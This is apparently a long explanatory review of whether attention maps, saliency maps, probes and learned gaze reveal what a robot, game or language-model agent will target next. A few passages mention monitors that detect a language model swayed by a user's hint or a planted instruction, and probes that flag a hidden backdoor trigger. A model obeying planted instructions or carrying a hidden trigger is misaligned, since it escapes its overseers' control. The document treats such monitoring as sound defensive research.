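# Whether attention and internal salience reveal an agent's next action target

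## What would count as an internal signal revealing an agent's next target?

An artificial agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions. It may be a robot arm clearing a table, a game player pushing boxes through a maze, or a language model that calls a search engine and edits files. Most current agents choose actions with a neural network, whose internal activity can be inspected at every step before the action happens. Researchers have therefore asked whether that activity can be used to predict what the agent will target next. One practical use is the safety filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which identifies the object a robot arm is heading for and steers the arm clear of everything else.

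The *next target* is the object, place, subgoal or tool call that the agent goes on to pursue. A *readout* is any procedure that guesses the next target from the network's internal state. Attention maps, saliency maps, small classifiers and the gaze of a robot that has learned to look before it reaches can all serve as readouts. Readouts are hard to judge because one can score well without reflecting the agent's choice.

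### Policies, transformers and attention

An agent's *policy* is the trained network that turns observations into actions. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) defines a policy π(s, a) as the probability of taking action a in state s, for example of turning left at a given junction. Knowing the policy is not enough to predict where the agent will be in ten steps, because that also depends on states it has not yet encountered.

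Many robot policies are now *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which build on a network trained on images and text and learn to produce movements. One such model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, recurs in this research. In Park and colleagues' set-up, it takes in an image from a fixed camera, another from the robot's wrist, a reading of the arm's position and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". It outputs a short sequence of actions, each a small shift and rotation of the hand plus a command to the gripper.

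Most VLAs and language models are *transformers*. A transformer cuts its input into *tokens*. A token can be a word or part of a word, a small square patch of an image or, in some robot policies, a slot for a future movement. Each token has a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of *layers* updates all the vectors, one layer after another. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts of a standard layer: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a second part that transforms each token by itself.

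The attention step is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value, and Q, K and V collect these for all tokens. QKᵀ scores every query against every key. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key, keeps them from growing just because the vectors have more entries. The softmax then turns each token's scores into *attention weights*, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The token receives the average of the values, weighted by its attention weights. For example, suppose the word "mug" has scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three image patches, and there are no other tokens. The softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two thirds of the weight is on the first patch. If the mug is in that patch, a heat map of the weights is brightest over the mug.

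Each layer runs many such *heads* in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds up their outputs, so a network with 12 layers of 12 heads yields 144 maps at a single moment. For robots, *name attention* maps run from the words naming an object to patches of the camera image, while *action attention* maps run from the tokens that produce the movement to those patches. The two may be strongest on different objects, and neither shows what later layers do with the information.

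### Other tools and two terms

A *saliency map* shows how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Researchers compute it by tracing gradients back from the output to the pixels, or by covering parts of the image one at a time. If hiding a mug greatly changes the predicted movement but hiding a plate does not, the map is bright on the mug.

A *probe* is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that learns to predict some property from a frozen network's activations. For example, one could record a middle layer's activations at the start of a thousand episodes, label each episode by whether a robot arm later grasped the mug or the bowl, and train a probe to predict the label.

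*Activation patching* copies internal activity from one run into another to see whether behaviour changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with an image network they had trained to count shapes. They copied the activity for a second shape in one picture into a run on a picture with only one shape. The network's count went from 1 to 2, provided they copied the activity in an early layer.

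The usual score for a readout with a yes-or-no answer is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a "heading for the mug" probe gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two mug episodes and 0.7 and 0.2 to two others. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC measures only ranking and doesn't set a threshold for stopping the arm.

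*Distribution shift* means that the cases a network encounters in use differ from those in its training. For example, a policy trained only with the butter on the left of the tray faces a distribution shift when somebody puts it on the right. Freeborn (2026) warns in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a network that predicts accurately only within the narrow range of its training data may fail catastrophically outside it. A probe also learns from data, so it runs the same risk as the policy it is used on.

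### Decodable, predictive, causal

Suppose a probe on a robot's activations identifies a mug as the next target, and the arm then takes the mug. One could report that the target was decodable from the activations, that the probe predicts behaviour, or that the signal helped cause the reach. People often conflate these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

Decodability, the weakest of them, means that a probe can extract the information from the activations. Accuracy on examples outside the probe's training set is evidence for it, but a flexible probe can also find patterns in noise. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same inputs with random labels. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. An accuracy of 95% would be weak evidence if the probe reached 90% on random labels, and much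 stronger evidence if it reached 55%.

An accurately decoded signal may represent something other than the agent's next target. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on two robot policies. The probes recovered the object named in the instruction almost perfectly, but the arms mostly went for a different object, so the probes would have failed to predict the arms' targets.

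A readout counts as predictive only if it identifies the target before the agent acts, on new episodes, and more accurately than a prediction made without access to the network's internals. The layer, head and moment of reading must be fixed beforehand, because a network has many layers and one of them will look good on any given test set by luck. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of policies that can abstain from acting, addresses this by choosing the layer using only the training data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) sets a similar standard, under which good ranking on held-out cases establishes only that a representation is accessible. A claim of predictive value also requires comparison with a strong baseline that uses the observable information available at the same moment, and a working alarm must meet further requirements.

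Correlation cannot establish the causal claim that changing the signal would change the target, so testing it requires an intervention. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observed that early probing work had largely assumed that a network uses what a probe finds in it. The counting network contradicts that assumption. It gives its answer from a single summary token, and by the middle layers a probe could read the count from that token with over 90% accuracy. Yet Huang and Chang found that swapping the token between runs had no effect until the final layers. The middle-layer tokens lying on the shapes held only a weak trace of the count, but swapping those did change the answer. This was one network tested on synthetic squares and rectangles, so the result shows that such a mismatch can occur but is little evidence of how often it does.

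*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for a model judging factual statements. The features that a probe weighted most overlapped only weakly with those that the model's output was sensitive to. Removing the features common to both groups flipped the output far more than removing equally many probe-only or random ones. The random sets are a necessary control because almost any damage to a network may change its behaviour. If removing information leaves behaviour unchanged, that doesn't show the network wasn't using it, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold the same information in several places.

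To give advance warning of an agent's next target, a signal strictly needs only to predict it. Barez and colleagues make this allowance for probes that detect a hidden trigger in a language model, because the probes are meant to raise a flag and the mechanism can be worked out later. Causal evidence still affects how far to trust the warning. A signal that only correlates with the choice in familiar scenes can stop predicting it when the scene changes. This is less likely if the signal drives the choice.

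### Why behaviour has to define the target

Scoring a readout requires a correct answer to compare it with. The instruction is readily available, but it can be a very bad label. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave four VLAs 24 new, feasible instructions that recombined familiar actions and objects in a kitchen scene. None of the policies completed any of them. In 17 of the 24, OpenVLA instead carried out a task from its training. Scoring against the instruction in those cases would mark a readout wrong even if it correctly identified OpenVLA's target.

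Behaviour gives a sounder label, though the researcher still has to choose which event counts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, record where the gripper first closes. Jiang and colleagues count a committed approach separately from a finished task. In one simulated test, π0.5 approached the object it associated with the scene in 86.5% of trials but completed the task with that object in only 69.5%. A label that required success would discard the trials in which the arm approached that object but didn't complete the task, even though its target was clear. Chung and colleagues ask whether an agent playing the box-pushing game Sokoban will stand on a marked square within five steps. Any of these labels can work if the researcher fixes the event and the time window before looking at the readout.

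The choice of readout can also make it hard to separate the agent's next target from the instruction. To find a useful attention head in π0.5, Park and colleagues ran four episodes and scored every head by its attention to the object the task called for at each stage, first the item to pick up and then the place to put it. When an episode goes as instructed, that object is also the next target, so the score cannot distinguish a head that tracks the arm's choice from one that tracks the instruction.

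### What a readout has to beat

An internal readout adds nothing if it predicts an agent's next target only as well as a method that relies on outside observation. Someone watching a robot can already guess its target fairly well from the instruction, the nearest object, and the motion so far, which becomes very informative towards the end of a reach. *A Grasping Movement Intention Estimator for Intuitive Control of Assistive Devices* (2024) describes a system that does this for human hands with no access to the brain. For each object, it computes the distance from the hand, the rate at which that distance is changing, the distance expected a moment later, and how many rays cast along the predicted path hit the object. It then selects the object with the highest combined score.

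Roboticists have a measure of how early a motion gives its goal away, which they call *legibility*. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) defines it at a given time as the probability assigned to the robot's actual goal after observing the motion up to then. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a version for the whole path:

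Legibility = ∫ P(g\* | motion up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

Here g\* is the true goal, both integrals run over the length of the movement, and f(t) gives more weight to early moments. When two targets are side by side, a straight reach is efficient but ambiguous, so an internal signal could help. If an observer gives the true target a 50% probability for the first second and 95% afterwards, a readout of that signal is useful mainly in the first second.

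Adding internal information to what an observer can already see has improved predictions of an agent's behavior greatly in some cases and not at all in others. Chung and colleagues trained predictors to name an agent's next five moves in Sokoban, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, an agent that searches through imagined futures before each move, a predictor given only the current state and action was right 40% of the time. Adding the line of play that MuZero had explored most raised this to 87%. Two other agents had no explicit plan to read. Their internal activity helped moderately in predicting their next moves, but not at all in predicting whether they would step on a marked square.

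Studies of language models need a text baseline for the same reason. *Why2Speak* compared its probes with a simple word-frequency classifier trained on the prompt. Before the model had written out any reasoning, the probes were only modestly better than the classifier. Much of their apparent predictive ability therefore came from prompts that made the decision easy to guess. After the reasoning, the probes did much better than the classifier.

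In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison. They trained monitors to predict whether a language model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or a planted instruction, using activations either from the original run or from the same model run on a paraphrased, reformatted or re-prompted copy of the conversation. Monitors using the original activations consistently performed better, but by at most 0.014 AUROC over the best alternative. The advantage could be notably larger in cases where a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour, which are also the cases where the input's wording is least useful for prediction.

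Information theory gives a reason to expect a probe to outperform an outside predictor only modestly. If a network computes its activations A from observations O by a fixed rule, then I(Y; A | O) = 0, which means the activations give anyone who has O no further information about a future event Y. As Gao notes, an ideal predictor with all of O and unlimited capacity would do at least as well as any probe. A probe can therefore outperform only a predictor that has limited data and computing power or sees only part of O. The result does not apply when the activations depend on something the outside predictor lacks. For example, π0.5 generates each sequence of movements from random noise, so an observer who cannot see that noise is missing part of the input.

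### A worked example with 100 episodes

In an example with invented numbers, a robot habitually picks up one particular object in each scene. In 90 of 100 episodes, the instruction names that object, and the arm takes it every time. In the other 10, the instruction names a different object, and the arm takes the habitual object in 8 and the instructed one in 2.

One hypothetical readout repeats the instruction, and a second always gives the habitual object. A third gives a noisy reading of the arm's actual target and is correct nine times in ten, whatever the scene.

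| Readout | 90 agreeing episodes | 10 conflict episodes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the instruction | 90 right | 2 right (20%) | 92% |
| Names the habitual object | 90 right | 8 right (80%) | 98% |
| Noisy reading of the real choice | 81 right | 9 right (90%) | 90% |

The only readout with any information about the arm's choice ranks last in the overall column. This is because nine tenths of the episodes are easy ones, where the instruction and the habit lead to the same object and a guess based on either is right. The instruction readout scores 92% overall but only 20% on the episodes where the instruction and the habit lead to different objects, which is worse than guessing at random between the two.

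Predicting the target better than the instruction does is not enough. Always guessing the habitual object requires no access to the network, yet it is right in 8 of the 10 conflict episodes, compared with 9 for the real reading. Ten episodes are too few to separate the two. A thousand conflict episodes at the same rates could, with about 800 correct for the habit guess and 900 for the real reading. The most informative would be the roughly 200 in which the arm went for something other than the habitual object, because the habit guess would miss all of them and the real reading would catch about 180. Ordinary test scenes supply few such cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that in a familiar scene the object sits exactly where it sat in training, so a policy that locates the object and one that returns to a remembered place reach for the same spot until somebody moves the object.

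## Does gaze predict what a person, or a robot trained to look first, will reach for?

People's gaze often reveals what they will reach for next, because their eyes usually land on an object before their hand starts moving towards it. Roboticists have used this idea to train policies that choose a gaze point first and then a movement. Whether that gaze point predicts the robot's next target depends on how reliably a look leads to a reach, and on how closely the robot's movements have to follow its gaze.

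### How far the eyes lead the hand

In *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999) recorded three people each making tea in a small university kitchen. A head-mounted camera showed where the eyes were pointing to within about one degree, and a second camera filmed the room. The researchers timed 137 actions on objects, such as lifting the kettle or removing its lid, by going through the films frame by frame. On average, the eyes jumped to an object 0.56 seconds before the first sign that the person was going to handle it, such as the start of an arm movement. The eyes moved on to the next object 0.61 seconds before the hands had finished with the last one.

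The lead varied widely. It averaged 0.43, 0.57 and 0.68 seconds for the three people, and each person's standard deviation was larger than their average. Half a second therefore describes a whole session fairly well but is a poor guide to any single reach. The lead also vanished once, when a plan changed abruptly. As one man was putting the lid on the kettle, somebody pointed out that he had filled it for far more than one cup, and his body, eyes and hands all changed course within a tenth of a second of each other. This was only one episode, but sudden changes of target are the ones it would be most useful for a monitor to detect early.

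Mental effort seems to shorten the time between looking at an object and touching it. *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks* timed people as they poured water and added milk, with ten people in each condition. Gaze preceded touch by an average of 0.18 seconds under low mental load and 0.08 seconds under high load, although most individual looks came about half a second ahead. Because the arm starts moving before the touch, gaze would lead the start of that movement by less.

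Body movement can signal the next target before gaze does. In 42% of the tea-making actions the whole body moved, and the trunk began to turn an average of 0.61 seconds before the eyes reached the object. An onlooker could therefore tell roughly where the person was heading without tracking the eyes, though gaze is more specific because it picks out an object.

*Attention and Information Acquisition* attributes much of the delay between eye and hand movements to the arm's greater inertia. The brain appears to send the two commands close together, and may even send the hand's first, so the fact that the eyes move first does not show that the brain directs them to the target before it directs the hand.

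### When a look does not lead to a reach

Predicting a grasp from a look is harder than finding the look that preceded a known grasp, which is what timing studies do. Land and colleagues recorded 1,358 eye jumps in the three sessions, or about ten for every action they timed. Many were repeated looks at an object the person was already handling. Once an action was under way, fewer than 5% of looks went to something irrelevant, but during a search people looked at many objects they never used.

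Land and colleagues sorted the looks whose purpose they could identify into four kinds. *Directing* looks go to a place that the hand, or something in the hand, is about to touch. *Guiding* looks help bring two objects together, such as a kettle and its lid. *Checking* looks monitor a condition such as the water level, and *locating* looks find an object for later use. A predictor needs directing looks, but a locating look can fall on the same object. One man found the sweeteners twice while searching for other things, and picked them up 68 seconds after the second look. People also look at obstacles they mean to steer around.

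In longer tasks, people often look at objects they will use later. Sullivan, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *Look-ahead fixations during visuomotor behavior*, studied these looks in people putting up a tent. Only 35% of the looks came within 10 seconds of the person handling the object, and 75% came within 100 seconds. Fewer than half went to objects that mattered for the current subtask. A system that treated each look as a sign of the next target would often pick an object that the person used only several steps later.

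People also do some things without looking first. One of the tea makers lifted the lid off the teapot while looking around the room, and he adjusted the tap several times while watching the water. Once his hand had found the object, touch was enough to guide the action.

Gaze probably predicts what a person will reach for best when the task gives them little reason to look elsewhere. *On the Visuomotor Behavior of Amputees and Able-Bodied People During Grasping* examined how much time a prosthetic hand would have to infer from its wearer's gaze what the wearer wants to grasp. After a spoken cue, people's eyes settled on the target in about 150 milliseconds. This is promising for a prosthesis, but the cue had started a grasp, so the task involved little of the searching and planning ahead that make gaze ambiguous in a kitchen.

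### Attention or intention in the monkey brain

People and monkeys can also attend to a place without moving their eyes, which is called *covert attention*. This is why neuroscientists have long disagreed about the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the monkey brain. Each LIP neuron responds to one part of the visual field, its receptive field, and many fire before the monkey makes a *saccade*, a rapid jump of the eyes, to that part. Some neuroscientists interpreted this activity as an intention to look there, and others as attention to the place. Ordinary trials cannot distinguish the two, because a monkey attends to the place it is about to look at. Similarly, a heat map that is brightest over a mug doesn't show whether a robot is going to reach for the mug or is only attending to it.

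*Intention-related activity in the posterior parietal cortex* (Snyder, Batista and Andersen, 2000) reviews an experiment, first reported in *Coding of intention in the posterior parietal cortex* (1997), that kept the place fixed and varied the movement. A light flashed briefly in a dark room, and the monkey had to remember its position until it was time to move. A red flash called for a saccade to that position and a green flash for a reach. About two thirds of the neurons in LIP and neighbouring areas were significantly active during the delay for just one of the two movements. If the neurons encoded only attention to the spot, the colour should have made little difference.

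The other third were active for both saccades and reaches, so their activity could have reflected either attention or the intended movement. The researchers therefore had the monkeys plan a saccade and a reach at once, in opposite directions. About half of the ambiguous neurons then followed only one of the two plans, raising the share of neurons that reflected the intended movement to 84%. Critics objected that a reach might need less attention than a saccade. Snyder and colleagues replied that less attention should have lowered activity everywhere, but when monkeys planned reaches, LIP became less active and a nearby region became more active. In another task, monkeys planned two saccades in a row, and 77% of LIP neurons encoded only the next one.

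Bisley and Goldberg (2003) measured attention separately from the plan. Their monkeys also planned a saccade to a remembered spot, but before moving they had to read a faint symbol that told them whether to go ahead. They could read fainter symbols where they were attending, which was normally the planned spot. On half of the trials, an irrelevant light flashed during the delay, sometimes on the opposite side. By 200 milliseconds after the flash, this advantage had moved to the flash's location, and by 700 milliseconds it had returned to the planned spot.

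Activity in 41 LIP neurons followed the same course. Attention was wherever activity was highest, and neither location had an advantage during the 80 to 90 milliseconds when activity for the two was equal. A readout that took the most active location as the next target would have picked the irrelevant flash until about 0.34 seconds after it appeared in one monkey and 0.46 seconds in the other. Activity at the planned location hardly changed during that time, so the plan could still be read there.

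To settle the debate, Bisley and Goldberg's later review, *Attention, Intention, and Priority in the Parietal Lobe*, proposed that LIP is a *priority map*, in which activity reflects how much each location matters to the animal, whether because something flashed there or because it offers a reward. In their account, the visual system uses the map's peak to direct attention, and the eye-movement system uses the same peak when it is time for a saccade. In visual search, neurons responded identically to targets and distractors for about the first 70 milliseconds. Their activity depended on where the monkey was about to look only after that, so an earlier reading of the map could not have predicted the choice.

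The proposal accounts for activity without any movement. In *Neuronal Correlates of the Set-Size Effect in Monkey Lateral Intraparietal Area*, LIP neurons fired strongly for an attended target in monkeys trained to keep their eyes still. But when Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018) temporarily inactivated the area to see which choices would change, they concluded in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* that its role was largely specific to one kind of movement, which a general map of attention would not predict. They also noted that the field still had no strong consensus.

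### GazeVLA, a robot that predicts a gaze point first

A robot's designers can avoid some of this ambiguity by building a gaze step into the policy. For *GazeVLA*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on more than 150 million frames of first-person video, using recordings of people's hands and gaze. They then trained it on a small set of human and robot demonstrations. The robot demonstrations had no gaze labels, so whatever the robot learned about where to look came from people.

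At each round, the network first predicts a gaze point from the camera image and the instruction. It divides the width and height of a 224 × 224 pixel image into 224 bins each, so that it can express the point as tokens and generate them as a language model generates words. A second module then produces a sequence of movements, using the gaze tokens along with the image, the instruction and the robot's current position. In symbols, the policy is

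π(a, i | s, o, l) = π(i | o, l) · π(a | i, s, o, l)

where i is the gaze point, a the sequence of movements, s the robot's state, o the image and l the instruction. The first factor is the probability of choosing that gaze point, and the second is the probability of the movements given that point and everything else. The gaze step adds about 12 milliseconds of computation. In the simulated tests, each round set the next full second of movement.

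The training data made this gaze easier to interpret than a person's. Li and colleagues removed rapid eye movements, unreliable readings, and stretches of video in which no hand touched an object. For the later demonstrations, they asked people to concentrate on the objects needed for the task. The training data therefore excluded much of the searching and idle looking that complicates human gaze.

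On the human recordings, the predicted gaze point missed the real one by an average of 4.8% of the image diagonal. That is about 15 pixels, although the paper gives 11, which would be 4.8% of the image's width. If two mugs sat 20 pixels apart, this error could put the point nearer to the wrong one. More importantly, the error measures agreement with where people looked. Li and colleagues do not report how often the robot's gaze point fell on the object it then grasped, which we would need to know to judge how well the point reveals the robot's next target.

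Across six simulated two-armed tasks, with 100 trials of each, GazeVLA succeeded in 49% of trials in familiar conditions, compared with 41% for π0.5. Adding distracting objects cut these rates to 28% and 22%, and changing the lighting cut them to 27% and 23%. GazeVLA still did better, but both policies kept a little over half of their original success rate in each case. The gaze step, or the human video that came with it, seems to have improved performance in general without giving much added protection against changed scenes.

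Comparing the full policy with a version trained on the same data but without the gaze step better isolates the effect of gaze. In a real pick-and-place task, the full policy succeeded in 19 of 20 familiar trials and the version without gaze in 16. With new positions, new objects or a new background, the full policy was ahead by one or two successes out of ten each time. It did better in every condition, but the samples are very small.

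The most direct evidence that the gaze point influences the target comes from a task in which the robot puts several fruits into a container. Li and colleagues manually moved the predicted gaze point from one fruit to another, and the arm then grasped the fruit at the new point. They describe the effect as consistent and show examples, but they give no number of trials or success rate, so the test shows that editing the gaze can redirect a grasp but not how often it does. The instruction to collect the fruit also didn't specify an order, so it didn't conflict with the edited point.

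### ActGaze, a gaze map learned from the policy's own errors

Human gaze is not the only possible teacher. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, started with a π0.5 policy that could already do its tasks, and measured which parts of the image it needed. They masked a whole camera view or blurred a small block of patches, and recorded how much worse the policy became at predicting the demonstrated movement. For a region S of the image I, the score is

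r(S) = L(I with S hidden) − L(I)

where L is the error in the predicted movement. If blurring a socket raises the error from 0.002 to 0.010, for example, the socket scores 0.008. If blurring the table leaves the error at 0.002, the table scores zero. A low score can also mean that the policy got the same information from another camera. Zhu and colleagues then trained a small additional network to predict the relative scores from the unaltered images, which gave them a gaze map without any human eye recordings. Finally, they trained the policy again, with a penalty for any difference between its action attention and this map.

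The researchers had people mark the relevant regions in sample frames. These regions shifted from the object to its destination as each task progressed. The original policy put 16.3% of its action attention on them, yet it succeeded in 154 of 200 real trials of fine assembly, such as pushing a hose into an opening less than half a millimetre wider than the hose. A policy can therefore perform well while most of its action attention lies elsewhere, although the marked regions were small, so 16.3% may still be more than their share of the image. After the extra training, the share of attention on these regions rose to 35.7% and the number of successes to 183.

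Zhu and colleagues also changed the scene in one task, which was to fit two toy bricks together. In the usual scene, the improved policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and the original in 18. With extra bricks scattered around the target, the improved policy succeeded in 15 and the original in 13, and under a strong lamp both succeeded in 11. Differences of one or two trials are too small to show whether the extra training protects against clutter, and there was no sign that it helped with lighting. Zhu and colleagues warn that blurring produces unnatural images and that the map inherits the original policy's biases. They treat the scores as estimates of relevance, not as strong causal effects.

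The ActGaze map is also limited as a readout of the next target because it marks whatever matters for the current movement, which may be the object in the gripper, the place where it will go, or both. After training, the policy produces movements from the images, the instruction and the robot's state, without using the map. Moving the brightest spot on the map would therefore not redirect the arm, whereas moving GazeVLA's gaze point did.

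### Could the action ignore the gaze token?

Human gaze is informative partly because only the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, sees fine detail. People therefore have to point their eyes at whatever they need to see clearly. They can still act on an object without looking at it, as the man who lifted the teapot lid did, but they see it less sharply. GazeVLA has no fovea, and its gaze token is informative because the policy must produce it before the movement and then feed it to the module that generates the movement.

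A transformer with ordinary attention receives every image patch in full detail, and a patch that gets little weight in one head may get a great deal in another. Some game-playing agents are designed with a narrow attention bottleneck, but standard vision-language-action models (VLAs) are not. Ordinary training also doesn't require any particular head to attend to the next target.

The second factor in GazeVLA's formula includes the image o and the instruction l as well as the gaze point i, so the movement module has enough information to choose an object without the gaze token. The design doesn't prevent the module from learning to give the token little influence. Li and colleagues tested for this on the fruit task by replacing the predicted gaze with other inputs.

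| Gaze input | Success on the fruit task |
|---|---|
| The policy's own prediction | 65% |
| A person's gaze, recorded live | 65% |
| A point chosen by a vision-language model | 50% |
| None | 40% |
| Random points | 25% |

The token clearly matters, because the robot did worse with random points than with none. But it still completed the task in 40% of trials without any gaze, so it can choose and grasp objects in some other way. With random points, it succeeded in a quarter of trials. Success required collecting all the fruit, so the robot must sometimes have recovered from misleading points, though some random points may have landed on a fruit by luck.

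A stricter design would give the movement module detailed visual input only around the gaze point, as the fovea does in human vision. LFA, one of the policies Li and colleagues used for comparison, combines human gaze with this kind of foveated vision. It matched π0.5 in familiar simulated scenes, with 43% success, but fell to 14% with distractors and to zero under changed lighting. LFA is a much smaller network and lacks GazeVLA's pre-training, so we can't attribute the drop to foveated vision alone. But the result shows that a tighter link between gaze and action does not guarantee robustness.

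Closing the bypass completely could also make the robot less able to recover when the gaze point is wrong. Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between sensitivity, meaning how closely the action follows the gaze point, and robustness, meaning how well the robot recovers from a wrong one. They could shift the balance by changing how heavily training weighted the two kinds of error. If the instruction names the left fruit but the gaze point is on the right fruit, a highly sensitive policy will tend to take the right fruit, so the gaze point is a good warning of the mistake. A more robust policy may still take the left fruit, and a monitor watching the gaze point would then raise a false alarm.

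## When do attention and saliency maps misreport what drives a decision?

GazeVLA predicts a gaze point and then uses it to choose a movement. Most agents have no such step, so researchers have to infer what an agent attends to from its attention weights or from a saliency map. Much of the early work used agents that play Atari video games. The maps looked like pictures of an agent's intentions, so people often treated them that way, and hardly anyone checked whether the maps were right.

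### Blurring the game screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents that had learned Atari games by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards as feedback. To find out which parts of the screen mattered, they blurred one small region of the current frame at a time and recorded how much the agent's output changed. The saliency of the region around pixel (i, j) at time t is

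S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where I is the sequence of frames so far, I′ is the same sequence with the region blurred in the latest frame, and u is the list of scores, one per action, that the softmax turns into probabilities. Suppose an agent scores "left" at 2 and "right" at 1. If blurring the ball reverses these scores, the ball's saliency is ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1. If blurring a brick only lowers the score for "right" to 0.9, the brick's saliency is 0.005. Because the formula squares the differences, the map shows how much a region matters but not which action it favours. An enemy that the agent is fleeing and a prize that it is chasing can be equally bright.

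The network also estimates how much reward is still to come, and Greydanus and colleagues made a second map for that estimate in the same way. They used both maps to study Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often drill a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around above it and scores quickly. In one sequence, the reward map was faint at first, was bright at the far left of the wall 20 frames later, and stayed bright there for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

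In Space Invaders, the action map highlighted a particular alien shortly before the agent shot it. If the map did this reliably, it would show the agent's next target. But the evidence came from watching videos of three 2,000-frame episodes and noting what stood out, so we don't know how often the agent went on to shoot the highlighted alien.

As the ball approached, the Pong agent's saliency map showed little except the agent's own paddle, even though the agent was about to hit the ball. Greydanus and colleagues' explanation was that the ball and the opponent moved in a fixed way, so the agent hardly needed to check on them. Once the agent had played a winning shot and neither paddle could affect the outcome, the map centred on the ball.

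### An agent with an attention bottleneck

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built attention into the agent instead of computing a map afterwards. An image network turns each frame into a grid of keys and values. A second network, which carries the agent's memory, generates four queries, and each query produces one attention map over the grid. The agent receives information about the current frame only through the four weighted sums of the values, so a grid cell with almost no weight in any of the four maps has almost no influence at that step. This makes the maps more trustworthy than those of an ordinary transformer, though each cell also contains some information from neighbouring pixels and earlier frames.

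The agents played well even with the bottleneck. Their median score over 57 games was 407%, on a scale where 100% is human level, compared with 285% and 45% for two agents without it.

In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, the agent attended to possible routes along the corridors ahead of the player. When there was a ghost on a route, the agent attended to or took another route. This is the most suggestive Atari evidence that attention can precede action, but the agent also attends to routes it then rejects, so a corridor highlighted on the attention map may be one it is about to avoid.

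Bright spots meant different things in other games. In Breakout, attention settled on a point in the ball's path, and the agent moved towards the ball when it crossed that point. In Space Invaders, attention sat on either side of the ship, and the agent moved away when a bullet arrived there. Mott and colleagues called these spots "trip-wires". Reading every bright spot as a destination would be roughly right in Breakout but wrong in Space Invaders.

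Mott and colleagues also tested whether attention affected what the agent did. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they pasted a picture of an enemy fish into the video feed at a time and place where no fish had appeared during training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The pasted fish could not die, so the agent turned back and fired again when it was still there. The agent's attention clearly matched its next target in this example, but this is a single demonstration, and Mott and colleagues themselves cautioned that the maps may not capture everything behind a decision.

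### What happened when researchers changed the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 drew conclusions about an agent's behaviour from the maps, making 46 separate claims. Forty of these offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

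Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, which they had formed by watching saliency maps. They used versions of Breakout and Amidar that let them edit the game itself, for example by moving an enemy. Blurring pixels, by contrast, often produces a screen that the game could never show, and a network's response to such a screen may be a poor guide to how it plays.

Atrey and colleagues first tested the Breakout tunnel. If the saliency map was bright there because the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when the bricks moved sideways. Instead, saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, so the researchers also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left and, in a separate test, mirroring the whole scene. Neither change restored the original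 pattern. The brightness depended heavily on the positions of objects on the screen, so it was poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

In Amidar, the player covers a board of passages while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent was using the score to track its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: they periodically reset it to zero, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change reduced the agent's reward by a different amount, usually because the agent died early. Yet saliency on the score changed over time in nearly the same way as in the normal game, and changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered, but it gave almost no indication of when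 the agent was about to play badly.

The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, as the maps seemed to show. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues intervened to move the enemies, every correlation was between −0.07 and 0.04, so the apparent pattern was mostly absent. All these results came from one type of agent in two games, so we can't infer from them how often such readings fail, but they show how easily a person watching a map can find a pattern in it.

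### How much of a map comes from the picture?

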